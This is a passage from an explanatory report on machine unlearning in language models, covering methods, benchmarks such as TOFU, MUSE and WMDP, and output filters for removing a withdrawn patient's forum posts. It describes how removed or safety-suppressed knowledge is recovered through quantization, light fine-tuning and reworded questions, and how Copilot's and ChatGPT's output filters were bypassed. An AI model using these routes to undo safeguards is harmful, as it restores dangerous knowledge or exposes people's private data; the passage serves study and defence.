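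GRAM, the method from Roland and colleagues, does have an advantage when records are incomplete. In one experiment, they left half of the training data without subject labels. They then measured how much the models had learned about subjects they were supposed to lack, on a scale where 1 is the level of a model trained on everything. Training without the labelled texts on those subjects gave a score of 0.85, because the unlabelled ones were still in the data, while GRAM scored 0.60. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

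The score of 0.85 is a reason to be cautious about relying on retraining. If other members quoted her posts and the charity cannot find the quotations, part of her story will remain in the data even after a full retraining. It is unknown whether a module could absorb copies of one person's posts the way it absorbs virology.

### Saved checkpoints

A developer who didn't plan for removal may still have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, usually so that it can resume after a crash. If a checkpoint dates from before the model saw the data, the developer can restart there and repeat the remaining training without it. The removal is exact, but restarting from a checkpoint saves little computation if the data came early in the run.

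Amnesic unlearning avoids retraining. During training, the developer saves the change that each batch of data makes to the weights, and later subtracts the changes made by any batches that contained withdrawn records. Oualha lists it under exact unlearning and notes that it requires a lot of storage. That classification seems wrong for a model trained in the usual way, because each later change depended on the subtracted ones.

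Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint to estimate what the data did. They train the checkpoint, with weights θ₀, on the forget set alone, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference between the two is their estimate of the data's effect, and they subtract a multiple of it from the final model:

θ(unlearned) = θ(final) − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α controls how much they subtract. If they also have some of the data to be kept, they train the checkpoint on a sample of it and add back a multiple of the resulting change. On several benchmarks, the method often did better than others that use only the final model. It worked best with a checkpoint from shortly before the model saw the data, but checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still be effective. The result is approximate, because training an old checkpoint on the forget set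 alone does not reproduce the data's effect in the middle of a long run. The charity can repeat its short fine-tuning exactly, so it has no reason to use this method.

### Why the order of training matters

Methods that adjust a finished model usually aim for retrain equivalence, a looser standard than exact unlearning. It requires only that the adjusted model's predictions be close to those of a model retrained without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap as the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a set of test inputs, and counts the models as equivalent if that distance is at most a small number ε.

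They argue that local methods, which compute their adjustments from the forget set alone, cannot guarantee this for models trained in stages. Their proof concerns two simple linear models that train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and so end with slightly different weights. A developer then applies the same unlearning procedure to both, repeatedly shifting the weights to worsen predictions on the forget set. After enough steps *t*, the gap between the two models' predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where ρ is a positive number that depends on the data and the step size. With ρ at 0.05, fifty steps multiply this minimum by about 130. The two models end up too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model.

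Giving each model its own target, because the retrained model would also depend on the order of the stages, would help only for a while. The distance between the models keeps growing, while the distance between the two targets is fixed.

Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used three local methods to unlearn one dataset, a collection of refusals to unsafe requests. The models diverged within a few steps. In some cases, the order changed the effect of unlearning on school mathematics accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had been trained on the refusals last. In a separate test with six training orders, unlearning one wording of an answer also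 suppressed a second wording under two of the orders but left it likely under the other four.

The result means that a developer who has only the forget set and the finished weights cannot promise that the model will behave as if it had never seen the data. It does not apply to methods that also use the retained data or prepare for deletion during training, as SISA and FlexOlmo do. The charity's chatbot would probably be one of the slow cases, because the forum posts came last in its training.

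### When one person's removal exposes another

Exact unlearning protects the person who withdraws, but it can make other people's data easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned on text containing real e-mail addresses. They noted which addresses a model produced in response to a fixed set of prompts, deleted those addresses from the training data, and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the new model produced others that the first one had not. They repeated the process, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

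Repeating a training run can change what a model memorises even if the data stays the same, so they also trained five new models with nothing deleted. In all five comparisons, the models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than these did. The newly exposed addresses were already more predictable to the first model than the addresses that no model ever produced, which suggests that they had been close to extractable. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers and named it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised examples exposes the next.

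E-mail addresses remain a weak guide to whole posts, but fine-tuning again without some of the data is what the charity would do for this member. Before putting the new chatbot into service, the charity should run its extraction tests on her twelve posts and on the remaining members' posts, starting with the posts that came closest to being extractable from the old chatbot.

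## Approximate unlearning: the methods and what tests of them found

A company that put the twelve posts into the main training run of a large model cannot just repeat a short fine-tuning, as the charity can. Approximate unlearning is cheaper than full retraining because the company only trains the finished model a little further, to weaken what it learned from the forget set. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) needed only two data-centre chips for experiments of this kind on a model with 7 billion weights.

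Most methods minimise a combined error:

*L* = *L*(forget) + λ*L*(retain)

The first term shrinks as the model does worse on the forget set, and the second, weighted by λ, shrinks as it does better on the retain set. Without the second term, nothing in the training would preserve the model's other abilities.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent flips the sign of an ordinary training step. It replaces the weights *w* with *w* + η∇*L*, where *L* is the error on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting her posts. Developers hope this roughly reverses what training did.

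The error that gradient ascent increases has no upper limit. Once the model gives "Leeds" a probability of one in a million, gradient ascent keeps pushing towards one in a billion, about as hard as before. This changes weights that the model also uses to produce every other text. The model quickly drifts so far from its starting point that it produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. In one of their tests, the quality of forgetting peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. They found no clear pattern in when the peak comes, which makes it hard for a developer to stop there.

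Protecting the retain set helps but does not solve the problem. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. After two passes through the forget set, a Llama 2 model trained this way answered a question about a writer's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

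### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a training method that gives a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO uses only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget, so the developer doesn't have to decide what the model should produce in its place. The error to minimise is:

*L*(NPO) = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

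Here *p* is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set text, *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number. As *p* falls towards zero, this error also falls towards zero and can go no lower. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

*W* = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

*W* starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, a common setting, *W* is still about 0.67 when the text is a thousand times less probable than at the start, and about 0.02 when it is 10²⁰ times less probable. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

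If a 50-token passage becomes 10²⁰ times less probable and the loss is spread evenly, each token becomes only about two and a half times less probable. A token that once had a probability of 95% would still have 38%. Nobody could extract the whole passage by sampling, but a person who already knew the first half of a sentence might well get the name of the town. This is only an illustration, since the loss need not be even in practice. It fits a finding in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

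### Scrambling and editing internal representations

Some methods work on what happens inside the model instead of on its output. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer:

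*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *c***u**‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

In the first term, *h* is the model's activations, **u** is a fixed random direction and *c* is a large number, so training drives the activations towards noise. Later layers then receive no useful information when a question touches on the removed material. The second term keeps the activations on retained text close to the original model's activations, *h*₀.

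Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed the approach to remove dangerous knowledge. In the tests they describe, they set the direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt calling the model an expert from those for a prompt calling it a novice, rather than choosing it at random. Their benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The method cut the score of Zephyr 7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

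Although the average loss was small, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues wanted it to keep. The method protects only what the retain set covers, and theirs consisted of general Wikipedia articles. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this family of methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features matter. Unlearning one woman's posts on a patients' forum could likewise damage what the model learned from other members' posts about the same illness, which is the knowledge the chatbot is meant to provide.

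Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, aimed at much smaller targets: single memorised strings such as e-mail addresses. Their method makes direct edits to the weights, without gradient training:

1. It picks the two rarest tokens in the string, because an attacker needs every token and spoiling two is enough to break it.
2. It finds the layers where the model is already leaning towards one of those tokens, and within them the columns of weights, called neurons, that contribute most to it.
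3. It converts each of those neurons into a set of scores over the model's vocabulary, lowers the token's score until the token ranks far down the list, and converts the result back into weights.

REVS was tested on 205 e-mail addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorised during its original training, and on 200 sentences containing invented social security numbers that the model was later trained to memorise. The removal score reaches 100 when at least one of the two tokens targeted in a string drops out of the model's top 100 guesses. REVS averaged 98.9 on the invented numbers but only 59.7 on the real e-mail addresses, where NPO scored 24.3 and RMU 15.1. Some other editing methods scored higher than REVS but damaged far more of the strings they were supposed to leave unchanged.

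REVS also removed some memorised data that it was not meant to target. After the edits, the model could still reproduce only 66% of the other memorised e-mail addresses and 31% of the other web addresses. The edits were therefore imprecise, though a developer may not mind if the model recites fewer people's e-mail addresses. The model's general-knowledge score fell by less than half a point in the e-mail test. Ashuach and colleagues also gave attackers access to the model's internal layers, where a token can be visible even when it never reaches the output. REVS resisted these attacks best in every comparison except the one on Llama 3's e-mail addresses, where it came a close second.

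This is some of the best evidence on removing individual records, because the data was real and the model had learned it on its own. But a patient's story can be worded in many ways, unlike an e-mail address, which has only one correct spelling, so demoting two tokens would hide her postcode but not her diagnosis.

### The TOFU test

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argued that people use "unlearning" for two aims, removing the influence of certain training data and stopping the model from producing certain output, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without the twelve posts might still infer her diagnosis from what other members wrote. A model that refuses to discuss her may still retain everything it learned from her posts. Benchmarks for unlearning personal data mostly test for the first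 aim, by comparing the adjusted model with one that never trained on the forget set.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) makes that comparison practical. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because these people were invented, the models could learn about them only from the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all 200 authors and a reference model on only those to be kept. They then tried to make the first model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

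Looking only at whether the model still gives the right answer would be too crude, since it might merely have become unwilling to give it. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate a truth ratio for each question:

*R* = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

They adjust the probabilities for length. A low ratio means the model still favours the truth, even if it no longer uses the original wording. They calculate the ratio for every forget-set question on both the unlearned model and the reference model, then compare the two sets of results with a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov). The test's *p*-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the models are distinguishable, so unlearning has failed. A second score, model utility, combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so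 that one very bad result sharply lowers the whole score.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two versions of it that protect retained data, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. When Llama 2 7B had to forget two authors, its utility stayed stable but its forget quality never exceeded 0.01. With more authors to forget, any model that reached a high forget quality had become useless. In one typical run, performance fell most on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

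NPO did much better. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only NPO-based methods passed 0.05 when forgetting ten authors, and only NPO with training on the retain set did so for twenty while keeping most of the model's utility. With careful tuning, it also passed when forgetting half of the authors. Training on retained data improved both forgetting and utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserves the style of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model gives fluent, wrong answers about the forgotten authors. This counts as success by TOFU's standard because the reference model would do the same, but a real patient might object to a chatbot that invents a diagnosis for her.

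A pass on TOFU is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can miss a real difference, particularly with only 40 questions about two authors. Zhang and colleagues took each method's score when its forget quality was highest, and identifying that point requires the reference model. A company that uses approximate unlearning because it could not retrain has no reference model, so it cannot run this test on its own product.

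### MUSE and its six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using criteria based on what data owners and developers would each want. People whose data is removed would want the model not to reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that it was in the training data. Developers would want the model to stay useful and the method to handle large removals and successive requests.

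They tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights, using the Harry Potter books and a set of BBC news articles. To measure leakage they ran a membership inference test on the forgotten articles and on similar articles that no model had seen. The test produces a score called AUC, which is close to 0.5 when the two groups are indistinguishable. They then compared the unlearned model with a retrained one:

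Privacy leakage = (AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)) / AUC(retrained)

A result near zero is good. A strongly negative one means that the forgotten articles still look like training data. A strongly positive one means that the method overshot, leaving the articles less probable than text the model has never seen, which also gives them away. The main results for news were as follows, with the first, second and fourth columns scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text:

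| Model | Continuing the forgotten articles | Questions about them | Privacy leakage | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained data | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4% | 0 |
| NPO, plus training on retained data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
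| NPO, plus a penalty for changing predictions on retained data | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on articles it never saw, because a good model can guess parts of any news story. A score of zero therefore shows that unlearning destroyed the model's abilities, as the last column confirms. Gradient ascent had the least privacy leakage of the eight methods only because the resulting model could no longer do anything.

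After unlearning by NPO with training on retained data, the model could hardly continue the removed articles, so a developer who tested only for verbatim extraction would have wrongly concluded that the method had worked. The model still answered questions about the articles almost as well as the original did. Its privacy leakage of 105.8% also means that a membership test could tell the removed articles from unseen ones nearly perfectly. If the charity's model did this, a stranger with a copy of one of her posts could learn that it had been in the training data from the unusually low probability the model assigned to it.

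The ranking of methods can also depend on what is measured. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes matched tests on TOFU in which gradient ascent combined with training on retained data ranked below other methods because of its poor privacy score. Leaving privacy out of the total score reversed the ranking.

### One person's record and a dangerous subject

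Much of the evidence on whether unlearning lasts comes from attempts to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects, and it only partly applies to personal data. Li and colleagues aimed to use a sample of papers to remove a model's knowledge of a whole field, including facts that none of the papers contained. A developer honoring a withdrawal, by contrast, knows exactly which texts to remove and wants the model to keep everything it learned from other texts.

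The standards of success also differ. Unlearning succeeds on a weapons benchmark when the model scores close to guessing, and overshooting does no harm, but overshooting on a patient's data can expose her. An attacker trying to recover weapons knowledge may have expertise and a budget, while one curious about a patient may be a neighbour using a chatbot. However, a forum post may well be easier to remove than a whole topic, because the post appears in one or a few documents and the topic in thousands. Maini and colleagues take this view, and expect most requests to come from people who are rare in the training data.

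Even TOFU does not quite match the charity's case, because its models have to forget everything about an author. This member withdrew only twelve posts, so the model should forget some things about her and remember others. Maini and colleagues call this instance-level unlearning and leave it to future work.

### When lower precision brings the data back

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values available in its block of weights. Suppose these values are 0.02 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.103 to 0.108. Both round to 0.10, so quantization undoes the change. Unlearning methods designed to protect the rest of the model make small changes, which quantization is especially likely to undo.

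Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With unlearning methods that protect the model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that this attack needs no special prompts, no further training and no access to the forget set. A volunteer who compresses the charity's chatbot this way to run it on a laptop could restore the posts without knowing that anybody had removed them.

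Newer methods withstand quantization better. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* scored 19.4 on MUSE's questions about the forgotten news articles before quantization and 28.8 after it, still below the 33.1 that Lee and colleagues measured for a retrained model. Its score on the Harry Potter books fell. *TULIP* (2026) edits the layer at which an answer first becomes readable in the activations. At 8 bits it had the best forget quality of the methods compared, but it weakened at 4 bits, probably because the edit was too small to survive coarse rounding.

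Quantization can also make a model worse. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that text-overlap scores dropped in many unlearned models at 4 bits. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, therefore counts an improvement on forgotten material as recovery only if performance on comparable control material has not changed by as much. The test takes little compute, and any developer who might compress a model should run it on the compressed version.

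### When a little training brings it back

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model and see whether the removed material returns. Recovery is hard to tell from ordinary learning, since a model fine-tuned on biology will learn some biology. To separate the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the others. Learning one fact didn't help the model guess another, so a correct answer had to come from something still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports recovery of more than 88% in these tests.

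Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the dangerous knowledge from models treated with RMU by fine-tuning them on ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. Li and colleagues had reported that an automated search for adversarial prompts failed against their method after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded in fewer than 50 against the original model. That test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and it did not change the weights. The recovery after so little training suggests that RMU had made the knowledge harder to reach by prompting but had not removed it.

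These results concern subjects and general facts that models mostly learned in their original training. Deeb and Roger warned that tests on information added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for information from the original training. TOFU tests information added by fine-tuning. The charity's fine-tuned posts might therefore be easier to remove permanently than the same posts in a company's main training run. But the charity has less need for unlearning because, unlike the company, it can retrain its model.

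A model is most likely to relearn a withdrawn post by accident. The charity fine-tunes its chatbot on new posts every few months, and some of these will quote the withdrawn post's author or describe similar symptoms. Such training can make a model reveal other people's data, as Borkar and colleagues found with e-mail addresses. To test whether a treated model relearns suspiciously fast, *Open-MMUnlearning* compares it with a model that never saw the forget set, giving both the same amount of training. This comparison again requires the retrained model.

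### Distillation and other defences

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed the most promising answer to relearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first showed that even when they trained a model to imitate one never trained on the unwanted material, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the material back. The model's outputs had changed, but its weights still supported the old abilities. They then trained a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. Because the new model did not inherit the old weights, it learned the behaviour they wanted but not the hidden knowledge.

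Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation. A method that needs less adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise gives more protection but requires more training. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That result comes from small language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also improved robustness on the weapons benchmark.

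With this method, a company saves a fifth to two-fifths of the cost of retraining but gives up the certainty that retraining provides. It makes more sense for a dangerous subject, where nobody can find every relevant document to filter out, than for twelve known posts. It also cannot repair a failed removal, because if the unlearned model still answers questions about her, the fresh model will learn to answer them too.

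Other recent methods try to make the first removal more durable. *RepSelect* (2026) removed dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked the model with quantization and with fine-tuning on 282 documents, either biology web pages or unrelated Wikipedia text. These attacks raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning on documents chosen for relearning was at least as strong an attack against every method tested, so the 0.1-point result does not show that the knowledge is beyond recovery.

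### When a reworded question brings it back

Anyone who can query a model can reword a question, even without access to the weights. TOFU includes a reworded version of each question to test whether unlearning withstands this. *TULIP* reports that the forget quality of NPO and of a simplified variant dropped sharply on the reworded questions. Both methods lower the probability of particular answers to particular questions, so they can fail when the wording changes. TULIP's edit held up because it acts on the point inside the model where the answer forms, which different wordings of a question seem to share.

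This failure matters more to the people in the data than relearning or quantization, because any chatbot user can trigger it and most would do so without trying. The charity should test any unlearned model with sentences from her posts and also with questions a newcomer might ask.

### Comparing the model before and after

Unlearning can also create a new leak. Somebody who has both the old and the new version of a model can compare the probabilities they assign to the same text. If a passage has become much less probable while similar passages have not, somebody probably asked to remove it. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists attacks that recover features of removed data from such differences.

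Retraining a model without the withdrawn data does not protect that data from an attacker who also has the old model. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues attacked models from which the data had been removed exactly, by retraining. They used the old model's predictions to guide the new one towards text on which their predictions differed. This raised the rate of successful extraction, in some cases doubling it, and it also worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. The data leaks from the old model, which could be attacked alone, but comparing the two models helps the attacker locate the removed text.

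Developers who publish their weights cannot recall the old version, so each removal risks drawing attention to the person who asked for it. The risk is lower for a company that keeps its weights private, because users can only compare answers. The charity gave a copy of its chatbot to a partner organisation, and should have that copy deleted before handing over the new one. It could also handle several withdrawals together, so that the difference between versions does not point to a single person, but then the first person to withdraw has to wait.

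### Request after request

Withdrawals arrive one at a time, so each later round of unlearning starts from weights that earlier rounds have changed. Lee and colleagues split a larger collection of news articles into four parts and removed them one after another with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. The models' usefulness tended to fall significantly with each request, and it also fell as the amount of text in a single request grew.

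Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, went up to 300 requests, using invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. They score a model from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches one that never trained on the forget set:

Forget degree = max(0, 1 − |*F*/*F*₀ − 1|)

*F* combines three measures of the unlearned model's knowledge of the forgotten texts, and *F*₀ is the same combination for the reference model. The score penalizes too little knowledge as much as too much. An equivalent score for the retained texts is called retain utility.

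On Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent scored zero on both measures by the 60th request, and by the 300th the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. NPO's forgetting score fell from 0.25 after 60 requests to 0.12 after 300. Adding a penalty for changing predictions on retained data kept NPO at 0.59. PISCES, which edits the directions in the weights associated with a concept, also scored zero on both measures, although according to the survey it resists relearning unusually well after a single removal. It was built to remove concepts rather than a stream of separate records, which may explain the zero scores.

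FIT, Xu and colleagues' method, scored 0.73 on forgetting and 0.71 on retained texts after 300 requests, and the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge and mathematics. For each request, FIT leaves out passages that closely resemble earlier ones, chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning method depending on how strongly the text affects the model, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text. Xu and colleagues then compressed the weights to 4 bits and, separately, fine-tuned the model on retained data, unrelated data and a mixture of the two. FIT kept the highest forget degree after compression and after fine-tuning on the mixture, and stayed competitive in the other two tests. They did not give the attacker any of the removed texts because they consider such access unrealistic. Deeb and Roger's attack does use some of the removed texts, and an attacker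 could plausibly find a few on a forum where members quote one another.

Leaving similar passages out of a removal request protects the model, because removing the same phrases repeatedly damages its ordinary language. But two patients' accounts of the same illness can be very similar, and both patients have an equal right to removal. Xu and colleagues recognize this and add a check intended to keep details such as names in the request. A developer using the method would still have to explain to some people why it had processed only part of what they sent.

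O³, the closest competitor to FIT, trains a small adapter for the requests and uses a detector to decide when to switch it on. After 300 requests on the larger Qwen3 14B, it scored 0.86 on forgetting, against 0.89 for FIT. But O³ leaves the original weights unchanged, so the data stays in them and the result depends on the detector recognising each relevant question.

FIT's own forget degree on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. The score covers everyone removed so far, so one person's data may become less well hidden as the developer processes other people's requests. The developer therefore has to repeat the earlier tests after every new removal, which requires keeping some record of the texts it promised to forget.

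## Blocking the output instead of removing the data

With output suppression, a developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and tries to keep the posts out of its answers. This avoids the cumulative damage of repeated unlearning. The software may screen the question, instruct the model to leave the posts out, alter its predictions while it writes, or check the finished answer.

### Blocking a name

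In output filtering, as *GUARD* (2025) describes it, a set of rules or a second model checks each answer and replaces a forbidden one with a fixed reply such as "I'm not sure". The simplest filter is a list of names. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested name matching on TOFU's invented authors. It blocked every question about the authors to be forgotten when there were two and 92% when there were twenty, and it blocked no questions about the others.

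That result depends heavily on the test, because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. When newcomers to a patients' forum ask about fatigue, the chatbot can answer with one member's story without naming her, and a name filter would miss this.

Thaker and colleagues also had language models judge whether an answer contained information about anyone on the list. GPT-4 did this well. Llama 2 7B, given a list of ten authors, blocked so many answers that only about 10% of the questions about other authors still got a correct answer. Training a small classifier on top of the same model raised that share to 99%.

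In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT conversations broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. They soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Most of the other blocks probably also followed complaints about invented claims. Scorza's case is closer to a withdrawal of consent. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, he had described using a GDPR deletion request against ChatGPT, and OpenAI apparently responded by blocking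 his name.

The filter did not distinguish between people named David Mayer, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. Ars Technica reported that a prompt engineer had used an image containing the name in barely legible type to end a session. It also pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT away by including a blocked name in its text.

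The blocks also drew attention to the people on the list. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on one conspiracy forum. If a patient forum's chatbot broke off at one woman's name, anyone who asked about her would learn that she had some connection with the patient forum.

### Blocking a text

A developer who has the withdrawn posts can block outputs that repeat their wording. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offered a filter of this kind that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) got around it by changing the style of the code they gave Copilot, for example by writing the variable names in another language. Copilot then reproduced a well-known memorised function in the new style, and the filter didn't block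 it.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so researchers built a stricter one for open models. Before the model outputs a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that also occurs in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. To make the check fast, the researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports a match where there is none. The Bloom filter took up 1.6 gigabytes for a training set of about 800 gigabytes.

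The filter worked as designed and made the output much less similar to the training text on average. But some models still produced close copies with a misspelling, different spacing, or "&" in place of "and". Removing about one token in ten often didn't stop the model from following the passage. In tests without a filter, counting near-copies as memorised text as much as doubled the measured memorisation, and a verbatim filter would have let all of that extra text through.

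Private facts are also often shorter than ten tokens, so "Diagnosis in Leeds on 9 March" would pass the filter. A filter on much shorter runs would catch it, but would also block many ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues saved space by storing only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, which leaves out most of what a single person writes, so the charity would have to add the twelve posts to the filter deliberately.

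The filter itself would then reveal that her posts were in the training data. Nobody can read a Bloom filter like a text, but anyone who has it can check whether a given phrase is in it. Outsiders can do something similar by watching what a chatbot refuses to write. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats this as a general weakness, because an attacker who probes the filters around a model can learn significantly more about the training data than by querying the model alone. A stranger with a copy of one of her posts could try to get the chatbot to repeat it, and a block would suggest that the post had been in the training data.

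### Telling the model not to answer

Developers can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. Thaker and colleagues used one to tell several models to answer as if they had never heard of Harry Potter. The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's apparent familiarity with the books, but it also cut the model's score on an unrelated test of common sense from 57.7% to 18.9%. It reduced familiarity more in larger models, and most in GPT-4. On TOFU, a similar instruction did not change the model's answers.

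A list of instructions covering hundreds of people would be too long to send with every question, so Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, send only the relevant ones. Their software groups the texts to be forgotten by topic, and a language model writes one refusal rule in plain English for each group. The developer can then delete the texts. When a question resembles one of the groups, a language model reads the rules for similar groups and decides whether to refuse. With Qwen3 14B, this refused about 95% of the questions on the weapons benchmark and 3% of general-knowledge questions. An older filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues refused between 47% and 76% of the weapons questions, depending on the subject, and 28% of the general-knowledge questions.

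The charity's staff could read such rules and delete one if the member changed her mind. But the rule would be hard to write. A rule that recognised her story would have to describe it, so the charity would be keeping a summary of her illness after she withdrew consent. A broader rule against discussing the illness would block the questions the chatbot exists to answer.

A developer can also train the model to refuse. This changes the weights only to teach the refusal, so the memorised text can remain in them, as *Harry Potter* did in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

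Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, measured how much a model still has memorised when it is instructed to refuse. Their software detected questions about the TOFU authors that the model was meant to forget, and added the refusal instruction only to those questions. This scored 0.13 for two authors and 0.14 for ten, on a scale where 0 means the model still has the answers memorised and higher scores mean it has forgotten more. The scores are low because they depend on the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answers, which a refusal instruction barely changes.

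Thaker and colleagues argue that if outsiders can only send questions to a hosted model, blocking the output may be as protective as changing the weights. They tested the filters only with ordinary questions and did not try to break them.

### Changing the predictions

Other methods alter the probabilities themselves while the model is writing. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, take a smaller model that has never seen the withdrawn data and fine-tune two copies of it, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. For each possible next token, they then correct the large model's prediction:

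log *P*(new) = log *P*(original) − α × (log *A*(forget) − log *A*(retain))

*A*(forget) and *A*(retain) are the probabilities from the two small models, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model and the forget-set copy both give "Leeds" a probability of 90% after "I got my diagnosis in", and the retain-set copy gives it 1%. With α at 1, the correction divides the large model's probability for "Leeds" by 90, bringing it down to 1%. If the difference between the small models exactly matched the forget set's effect on the large model, the corrected predictions would match those of a retrained model.

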